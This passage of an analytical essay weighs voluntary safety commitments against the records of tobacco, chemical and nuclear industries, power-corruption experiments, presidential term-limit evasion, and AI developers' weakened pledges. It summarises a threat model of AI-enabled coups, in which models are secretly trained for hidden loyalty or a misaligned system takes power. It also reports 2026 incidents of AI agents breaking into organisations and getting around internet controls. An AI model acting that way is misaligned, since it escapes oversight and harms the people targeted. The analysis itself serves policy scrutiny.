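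The bias can also favor companies, because they advertise their gifts and hide their misconduct. The public didn't learn what the tobacco companies knew until insiders leaked documents and courts forced the release of millions more. If the lawsuits had failed, the "Frank Statement" might now look like an ordinary example of corporate responsibility.

Hindsight also distorts the record. Tobacco and CFCs are famous cases because the warnings about them were right. Companies that ignored a false alarm may be forgotten, or look sensible now even if their reasons were purely selfish. The choice of examples matters too. Ben & Jerry's, Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose founders or owners tried to protect a purpose by legal means, could give a different picture.

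Cases are still useful for learning how things happen. Exxon's history, for example, is enough to prove that a company can understand a danger well and play it down in public. But to estimate how much a promise changes behaviour, researchers have to choose companies before they know how each one behaved, and compare those that made the promise with similar ones that did not.

### A promise with no inspectors

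In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between one chemical company and another. Industry promises typically come from this kind of distrust. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations, found that they write environmental codes in industries that the public thinks unsafe or untrustworthy.

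In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each chose its own targets for pollution. Members graded their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By 2000 the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

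In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that American law requires factories to file, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below the estimated norm for its size and part of the industry.

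Companies that joined were dirtier than others of their size in the same line of business. Larger and better-known companies were also more likely to join, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical models, but this difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies.

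Meanwhile, the industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half. A company could therefore have joined Responsible Care, polluted much less a few years later and credited the programme. The programme would have looked successful unless someone compared its members with non-members, which were improving at least as quickly.

King and Lenox suggest that joining helped dirty companies hide their pollution. If every member can display the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell which ones are polluting, and a dirty company gains more from the badge than a clean one. They also caution that members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier than they were compared with other companies. That could explain why members started out looking worse and why they seemed to improve more slowly, since a company that is already fairly clean has fewer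 easy cuts left to make. The models that allow for fixed differences between companies should remove this bias if it stayed constant over time, and they also showed no benefit from joining.

Later research on the same programme found more mixed results. In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies of chemical plants between 1988 and 2001, using methods meant to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. One found that Responsible Care raised members' toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. The other found that it reduced accidents by more than half. A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the owner's plant, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. Companies therefore had more reason to use what they learned from one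 another about avoiding explosions than to spend money on cleaner air.

### Self-regulation with sanctions

After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear power companies set up an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors visit and grade every plant about every two years, and the companies' chief executives hear one another's grades in a closed meeting. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in the early 1990s and concluded that it had made the industry much safer.

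King and Lenox point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and that they competed less because governments regulated electricity prices. INPO also had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the regulator its private assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

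This is weaker evidence than the research on chemicals. Every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so Rees had no non-members to compare them with. The regulator also tightened its own rules after the accident, so INPO may deserve only part of the credit.

The threat of expulsion may also change who joins, because a polluter gains little from a membership that it will soon lose in public. In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations' programmes. Responsible Care had attracted dirtier companies, but a forestry programme whose sponsor did expel members for not complying had not.

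King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful schemes have three things in common: activists or the threat of regulation keep members in line, someone impartial checks compliance, and members can revise the rules. The chemical industry moved in this direction. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside checks, a defender of Responsible Care said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

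### A promise to everyone

In August 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies signed a statement saying that companies should deliver value to their customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as their shareholders. The Business Roundtable, the lobby group that published it, had said since 1997 that companies exist mainly to serve shareholders. Newspapers called the change historic. Three pairs of researchers tested whether it meant anything.

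For *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) read more than 600 documents from 128 of the companies that signed. In the two years after the statement, 105 of them updated their board governance guidelines. Only nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that put shareholders first. At 26 companies, shareholders proposed votes on carrying out the statement. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most said that signing did not require any changes. None of the 128 tied directors' pay to how the company treated workers or anyone else besides shareholders.

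Bebchuk and Tallarita examined companies' documents rather than their conduct, though, and had no comparison group. A company might leave its guidelines alone because it already treated people well. The Business Roundtable makes this argument, saying that the best chief executives had long run their companies this way.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) tested that claim in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*. They compared 141 companies that signed the statement with 3,961 that did not, giving the most weight to the non-signers most similar to the signers in size, profitability, debt and other respects. They checked which companies federal agencies had penalised in 2018, the year before the statement, and in 2020, the year after. Signers were 21 percentage points more likely to have committed a violation in a given year. The rate across the weighted sample was 54%, which implies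 roughly 65% for signers and 44% for non-signers. The difference was 14 points for breaches of labour law and 11 points for breaches of environmental law. The gap between signers and non-signers did not shrink after the statement.

The companies that signed are among the largest in America, and some, such as Walmart, are hard to match with a similar company. A company with more sites gets more inspections, and so more penalties, even if each site is no worse than average. Size could therefore explain part of the gap, despite the weighting. It is a weaker objection to the finding that nothing improved, because each company's size changed little over the two years. But two years is a short time to change a large company, and one of them was the first year of the pandemic.

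Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*. They argue that signing the statement was a costly signal, an act that is harder for an insincere party than for a sincere one, and not cheap talk, which is equally easy whether or not it is true. An executive who signed without meaning it was more likely to act against the statement later and be shamed for it. Companies that had signed were slightly more likely to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also had better ratings for how they treated workers and communities, and their ratings for communities kept improving.

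Neither result is very strong. The Russian one weakens if companies that suspended or reduced their business are counted along with those that left completely. The ratings, according to Raghunandan and Rajgopal, depend mainly on how much a company discloses and have little to do with whether it obeys the law. In their sample, too, the companies that signed had better ratings, but they also had more violations. Leaving Russia was also an unusual test, because the decision drew worldwide attention and most American companies did little business there. The statement may have helped to identify companies that care about their image, which matters in a highly public crisis but does less for a warehouse worker whose treatment gets no public attention.

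### How far the comparison carries to AI

Frontier developers have much in common with these companies. Their founders, staff and investors stand to gain enormously, while the risk is spread across people who own no shares. They also know more about their products than anyone outside. Governments and the public learned what was in the tobacco and oil companies' files decades late. Similarly, an AI developer can see how a model behaves months before anyone else has access to it.

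Safety commitments are harder to check in AI than in the chemical industry. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required thousands of factories to report the same figures every year, and they warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and there is no agreed way to measure how much danger each one adds. Cigarettes killed people steadily enough for doctors to count the deaths, but researchers could not count the harm from a rare AI catastrophe until it happened.

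The small number of AI developers might make a body like INPO easier to set up. But AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, whereas most American power companies in 1979 had a local monopoly and could often pass the cost of safety improvements on to customers. An AI developer that delayed a model after a bad grade from its peers would lose business to them.

The tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. Few industries have warned about their own products in this way. The warning deserves some credit because it makes it harder for the companies to plead ignorance later, and it invites regulation that a purely self-interested company might prefer to avoid. But a warning requires little sacrifice, and telling investors that a product could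 end the world also suggests to them that it is powerful.

DuPont is probably the best precedent for judging AI companies' warnings about their own products, because it also publicly accepted that its product might be dangerous and said it would act on the evidence. For more than a decade, it kept finding the evidence insufficient. Better science, a treaty that also bound its rivals, and a substitute it could sell finally led it to act. An AI developer that withholds its best model has no such substitute, and would be giving up a product that is nearly its whole business.

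## Do people who gain power use it for themselves?

Historical cases rarely show whether power makes people selfish, because selfish people may also be the ones who seek it. Robert Clive, for example, may have been greedy before he governed Bengal, or he may have become greedy by governing it. The difference matters to anyone who judges an AI company's founders by how they behaved before they were rich. Experimenters can test on a small scale whether power makes people selfish by assigning it at random.

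### Power in the laboratory

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 of whom acted as leaders. Each leader divided money with followers who sat in the same room but had no say and did not know who their leader was. A leader could accept a default split, give up a little so that the followers gained more, or gain 50 points while the followers lost a total of 60. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some also had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points while their followers lost 180. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose an option that left the group worse off.

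| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

A second experiment, with 168 leaders, lasted 15 rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% chose the harmful option. The researchers announced this result to everyone. They then picked 72 leaders at random, gave them two more followers after round 5 and added the most lucrative option after round 10. Among leaders who had rejected the harmful option beforehand, 81% of those with extra power chose it at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53% of those whose power had not changed. Extra power made leaders more likely to break their own rule, but about half broke it without extra power, when they faced a modest temptation and no risk of punishment.

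The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of power. Leaders with three followers split the same total loss among them, so each follower lost 20 points instead of 60, which may have made the leader feel less guilty. The fourth option also tripled what a leader could gain, so it tested greed as well as power. Outside the laboratory, power and larger potential gains usually come together.

Leaders who scored high for honesty on a personality questionnaire behaved less selfishly at the start. But Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of extra power. Power had more than twice as much effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low testosterone.

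DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues give character a larger role in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment to study moral identity, which is how much people's sense of themselves depends on being fair, caring and so on. In the experiment, students wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day, then each chose how many points, up to ten, to take from a shared pool. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and students with a strong one took about 5.5.

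Remembering power is different from having it, though, and Bendahan and colleagues point out that asking people to recall it can lead them to behave as they think the experimenter expects. Their own result is probably the better guide to what real power does. Character could still matter, because a questionnaire about honesty may miss what the moral identity scale measures.

*Does power corrupt the mind?*, by a different team (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019), used a similar money-sharing game. Leaders with more followers relied less on principle when reasoning about moral questions, and leaders with more options took more for themselves.

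Several better-known findings about power either failed to replicate or came from a flawed experiment. In 2010, researchers reported from a study of 42 people that holding expansive "power poses" increased testosterone and willingness to take risks. A repeat with 200 people in 2015 found neither effect, although the posers said they felt more powerful. Later studies also failed to replicate a 2012 finding, cited by Bendahan and colleagues, that people of higher social class behave less ethically. Large surveys found that such people were more likely to give and volunteer. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, but there was no control group and the organisers had coached the guards.

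The role of testosterone is also uncertain, and the evidence doesn't justify using testosterone tests to choose a chief executive. Bendahan and colleagues expected the hormone to matter partly because earlier work suggested that it dulls empathy, but in 2019 two trials with 643 men found no such effect. However, the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment with 206 people, half of whom learned that they would be "boss" of a group task. The experiment linked power to a more exploitative kind of narcissism in people with high testosterone.

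Leaders in the first Swiss experiment earned between $12 and $21 for about 15 minutes, and those in the second averaged $59. These are generous sums for students, but the results provide little direct evidence of how a founder with billions of dollars in shares would behave. Larger sums do not seem to make people more generous, since a 2019 review of many such games found that people gave away a slightly smaller share as the stakes rose. The greater difference is that the games show what people do when nothing restrains them. The students acted anonymously and could not be caught, whereas colleagues, journalists and lawyers watch a founder for years.

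### Presidents who would not leave

A president nearing the end of the last permitted term faces a far larger temptation, and the whole country can see the choice. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 occasions between 2000 and August 2018 when a president's final term expired, in 106 countries. It reports 60 serious attempts to get around the limit, which it describes as one-third of cases, although 60 out of 234 is 26%. Outside the strongest democracies, the rate was about half.

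Leaders who had first come to power in democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts. They all found legal or nearly legal ways around the constitution rather than simply ignoring it, and 40 of them succeeded.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Persuade the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a loyal successor and rule through them | 6 | 2 |
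| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Popular resistance defeated 12 of the 15 amendments that failed. The president's own party stopped two more, and Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped the other by refusing to let Álvaro Uribe run for a third term. Courts more often helped presidents stay in office, and played some part in 30% of the successful attempts.

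Two presidents who tried to stay in power failed because they needed other people's cooperation and did not get it. In Malawi, Bakili Muluzi tried to abolish his term limit in 2002 with bribes, a ban on some public gatherings and a party militia that intimidated opponents. He fell three votes short in parliament, after eight members of his own party campaigned against him. In Burkina Faso, tens of thousands of people protested in 2014 when Blaise Compaoré tried to extend his 27 years in office. Protesters burned down the parliament building, and the army then forced him to resign.

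All 16 of presidents' attempts to abolish term limits by amendment succeeded, but 11 of their 15 attempts to add one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because only very powerful presidents try for abolition, while those less sure of winning ask for only one more term.

Some of the presidents who made no attempt probably acted on principle, but others knew they lacked the votes. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay but didn't pursue it because he knew he would fail. The 26% therefore understates how many presidents wanted more time, and much of the effect of term limits may come from deterring presidents from trying to stay.

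### Those who gave power up

No law required George Washington to retire in 1797 or Nelson Mandela to leave after one term in 1999, so character must explain part of what they did. But both were old by the standards of their time, widely revered and safe from their successors, which made leaving easier. We also cannot tell from famous cases like these how common such restraint is.

Political scientists have found that leaders step down more readily when they expect good treatment afterwards. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit if it lets them come back later. Brazil's constitution forbids only a third consecutive term. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was extremely popular near the end of his second term, but he dismissed his supporters' proposal for a third, left at the end of 2010, and won the presidency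 again in 2022. Mauritania's Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz left on time in 2019, and a court later jailed him for corruption. His punishment may have been just, but it also gives other presidents a reason to stay in office.

Company founders usually have a softer landing than presidents, since they can give up the job and keep the shares.

### Founders who prefer control to money

Noam Wasserman, who studies entrepreneurs, describes many founders as choosing between being rich and being king. A founder needs investors and skilled people to grow a company quickly, and both tend to ask for a share of control. In 212 American start-ups that Wasserman studied, half the founders were no longer chief executive after three years. Investors pushed out most of the founders who stepped down.

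In 2017 Wasserman published a larger study of 6,130 start-ups. It looked separately at whether founders kept the chief executive's job and whether they kept a majority on the board. Each kind of control was associated with a valuation 17% to 22% lower. Founders who keep control may therefore be giving up a lot of money for it. The cause could also run the other way, because a struggling company may not attract investors strong enough to demand control.

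Founders who keep extra votes after a company goes public seem to do well for shareholders at first. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American companies with two classes of share to similar companies with one. The two-class companies were worth more when they listed, but the advantage disappeared after roughly six to nine years. Over time, controlling shareholders also tended to own less of the company relative to their votes, so they bore less of the cost of their own mistakes.

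The gap between ownership and voting power could become extreme at Anthropic. If the founders honour their giving pledge and keep the Class F share, they would own about 2% of the company but hold just over half the votes.

Share prices measure what investors expect to earn, so this research cannot show whether entrenched founders are bad for the public. It is still relevant because it shows that an arrangement made for a young company's needs can last long after those needs have passed.

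### OpenAI's founders in 2017

By 2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that a charity could not raise enough money to build AGI, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. The discussion quickly turned to control, according to emails that became public through Musk's later lawsuit and others that OpenAI published in response. OpenAI says Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew.

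On 20 September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He said the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even though Musk had said he did not want it. Sutskever wrote that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an AI dictatorship, and that it was therefore a bad idea to adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said that Altman's stated reasons kept changing.

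Musk replied that the others should either continue OpenAI as a nonprofit or do something on their own, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. He left the board early the next year. In private notes from that autumn, which also came out in the lawsuit, Brockman wondered what would take his wealth to $1 billion. Elsewhere in the notes, he wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk.

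The founders wrote these messages in private, before OpenAI had made any of them rich, which makes the messages better evidence of motive than a public statement. They are still imperfect evidence, because each side in a lawsuit chooses the documents that help it, and people exaggerate in negotiations. Within two years of founding an organisation to keep AGI from serving a few people, the founders were arguing over which of them should control it. Each of them may have sincerely believed that AGI would be safest under their own control.

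Musk needed Sutskever and Brockman to agree to give him control, and they refused, so he did not get it. Muluzi had similarly needed the support of his own members of parliament.

### If power needed fewer people

Advanced AI might remove that obstacle. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that it could let a very small group seize a country. A coup today requires soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the state running and many others to stay quiet, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do most of the soldiers' and officials' work, a plotter would need far fewer people to cooperate.

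Suppose each collaborator in a plot has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others, and one refusal ends the plot. A plot that needs 50 people succeeds 0.5% of the time, and one that needs five succeeds 59% of the time. Real plotters choose loyal people and can survive some refusals, so the true difference would be smaller.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several routes to a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the loyalty might survive after governments and armies adopted the model. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion and hacking. The proposed safeguards include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, inspecting them for hidden loyalties and giving several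 independent groups access to the strongest ones.

The main objection is that someone using AI to seize power would have to trust it. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* notes that such a plotter could not easily use humans to keep the AI under control. A misaligned system, meaning one with goals its users did not intend, might take power for itself. This should deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one might go ahead, and the public would be no better off if the AI won. The danger of a coup also depends on one group getting well ahead, because governments and rival companies with AI of similar strength could use it to detect and resist one.

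Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument relies on reasoning about capabilities that may not develop in the form it requires. The argument is most plausible when only one group controls systems that can replace whole organisations.

### Character or constraint

Constraints on leaders seem to predict their conduct better than their character does, but the evidence is only moderately strong. Research on term limits deals with real power and covers nearly every country that has them. It shows that presidents often try to stay past their limits, even after winning office democratically, and that when they fail, it is usually because other people resisted. But countries with strong constraints may also elect more scrupulous presidents, and nobody measured the presidents' character. The experiments measured character and assigned power at random, but they placed no constraints on leaders,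 so they cannot show how well constraints work.

Character still has some effect on how people use power. In one experiment, honest students took less at first, and Nelson Mandela stepped down after one term as president. But good behaviour before gaining power was a poor guide to behaviour afterwards, even over the experiment's 15 rounds. When assessing a founder, it is more useful to ask whose cooperation the founder still needs, and whether those people are in a position to refuse.

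## Have AI developers kept their safety commitments?

AI developers have made enough safety commitments since 2023 for researchers to check them systematically, but the results depend heavily on what counts as keeping a commitment. A company can do well on industry-wide commitments and still drop the one that would have cost it the most.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models for dangers such as help with weapons, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-made images and audio, report publicly on each model's abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer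 and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The commitments were worded too loosely to mark each one simply as kept or broken. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the original text. For example, a company earned the point for "empowering trust and safety teams" if it named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions and settled the rest with their co-authors.

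Wang and colleagues report that the 16 companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be very different from what they did. A company that guarded its weights perfectly but published nothing about it would score zero, though it might have good security reasons for not publishing. Other scores are inflated. The average for labelling AI-made content was 92%, but half the companies made no image or audio models, and most of those received full marks because they had nothing to label. Every company also received a point for joining a forum to share information, because all of them belonged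 to a consortium that the US government had set up.

The scores on individual commitments are more informative than the totals. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to give the government non-public information about their models, and only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams. So companies tended to provide more evidence of keeping promises that helped them sell their products than of keeping promises that gave others a say in their decisions.

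The study also cannot show whether signing changed anything, because it has no comparison group of companies that did not sign. The first seven signers averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group did better because its ordinary business already fitted the commitments more closely. Chemical companies in Responsible Care could likewise have claimed credit for cleaner factories even if joining had not caused the improvement.

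### Newer scorecards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries went further and promised not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, by the next summit in February 2025.

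Outsiders can easily check whether a company has a safety framework. When the deadline arrived, the watchdog group The Midas Project compared each company's policy with the parts of the promise. Most signatories had not met all of them, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). A month later, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed eleven published frameworks, although xAI's was only a draft. Two signatories, France's Mistral and China's Z.ai, had still not published one in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline.

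That last finding comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The table compares some of their grades with the White House scores.

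| Developer | White House score (to end of 2024) | Overall grade (2026) | Safety framework | Plans for existential risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B− | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google | 77% | C | C | D | C− |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C− | F | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D | F | F |

The two exercises rank the companies in almost the same order but give very different impressions of how well the companies are doing. Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had done anything that fitted their promises. The experts applied a far harder test by asking whether companies do enough to address the dangers they describe.

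The Future of Life Institute also has a point of view, since it campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Two of the 37 indicators in its index are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organised. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral told AFP that the index does not suit companies that let anyone download their models. The institute also cannot verify what companies tell it.

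Its most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anyone can check this without relying on the grades, by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies. For example, OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a replacement.

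### Four promises

Scorecards weight all promises roughly equally, so a company loses few points for breaking one that is expensive to keep. Four cases show more than the scorecards do about how promises fail.

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than "shiny products". About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20%. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but gave no figures.

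If Fortune's sources are right, this is the clearest broken promise of the four. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that share would be only 2.5% of the total three years later. OpenAI also named nobody to check whether the team got the promised computing power, so the public learned about the shortfall only because people left and talked.

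Google's lapse was milder. In 2023 it promised the White House that it would publish a report, including safety evaluations, for every significant new model. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to paying subscribers, and within days to free users. It published a short safety document on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of the month. Google said that the first release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model, and that it would publish the documents with the general release. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which it denied.

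The White House text set no deadline, so Google could say it had complied. But a safety report is most useful before people start using a model, and the public used this one for three weeks without a report. Publishing on time would have cost Google very little, unless finishing the report would have delayed the launch.

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published a list of uses of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and his colleague James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together.

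Google kept a promise for seven years even though it lost some military work as a result, and the main enforcers were staff who could resign. It dropped the promise once military AI had become a larger market and its rivals were entering that market. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. That timing fits the drift hypothesis well, although Google's leaders may also have come to believe that refusing such work would weaken democracies.

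The fourth promise was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework that Anthropic published in September 2023 and other developers imitated. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic now says it will consider a delay, depending partly on its competitors, and it no longer expects to pause if it lacks a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if rivals were racing ahead.

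The new policy added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its systems every three to six months and submit some of these reports to outside reviewers. The institute's expert panel gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade in the industry. But one panelist judged that the company had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" because it had promised to pause even if its competitors didn't, and now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what they do.

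### When plans change

Critics had already accused Anthropic of backing away from other commitments before version 3.0 appeared. Some early investors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, understood from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company would study powerful models but would not push the frontier forward. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its rivals' best models. Critics also point to earlier edits to the Responsible Scaling Policy, one of which removed a promise to define the next level of safeguards before training models that needed the current level. Until mid-2024, some severance agreements also barred departing staff from criticising the company or revealing that they had agreed not to. Critics argue that nearly all the changes weaken the company's commitments, so employees should expect the leadership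 to find a good reason for the next one too.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the supposed promise about the frontier rests on people's memories of private conversations, and that some employees describe it as a priority at the time rather than a commitment. They also argue that a company's leaders have to change their plans when they learn something new, and that calling a company untrustworthy tells people little unless the critic says what standard it should meet and how other companies compare.

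The last reply is fair, and Anthropic does better than its competitors in most published comparisons. The argument about changing plans is weaker for commitments, because a commitment is meant to hold even when the company that made it would rather do something else. A company that wants to be free to change course can publish a plan and label it as a plan.

A revision is also easier to defend if it responds to something new. Competition wasn't new, because Anthropic already knew in 2023 that rivals might not pause, and its original policy made an exception for a reckless competitor only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic gave two better reasons, both based on what had changed by 2026. Governments had not passed the rules that Anthropic hoped its policy would encourage. Tests had also proved worse than expected at showing whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made a strict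 rule about thresholds harder to apply.

Anthropic could be sincere about the new condition. A careful developer in the race model slows down when its lead is large and hurries when it is narrow, which is roughly what version 3.0 describes. But Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant, and every developer has reason to think its lead is small.

Anthropic has also followed its own rules when it could have argued that they did not apply. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for biological and chemical weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could no longer rule that out. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed the same set of protections, so that they no longer had to stop some employees with access to its systems from stealing a model. The protections also did not delay the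 launch, so this promise was easier to keep than a promise to pause.

### Restraint in 2026

Developers gave up more through restraint in 2026 than in any earlier year. A company deserves more credit for restraint if it acts before anything goes wrong and has little else to gain, so the table shows when each company acted and what else it stood to gain.

| When | What the company did | What had already happened | What else favoured it |
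|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | No incident | Its standing with staff and customers |
| April | Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations | No public incident | Fear of blame for cyberattacks; publicity for a powerful model |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its AI agents had attacked another company | Possible lawsuits and investigations |
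| August | Anthropic stopped outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations | Possible lawsuits and investigations |
| September | OpenAI stopped one training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent had got around its internet controls | Possible lawsuits and investigations |
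| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had failed internal tests, after a summer of incidents | Customers' dislike of unreliable agents |

The Pentagon dispute is the strongest of these cases. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model without restrictions and lost a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon then banned the company, which could have avoided the ban by agreeing. No accident had forced it to refuse, and no court would have held it liable for agreeing. But the promise it kept was narrower than it may sound. Reporters later asked Amodei about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a person had made the final decision, according to the Future of Life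 Institute.

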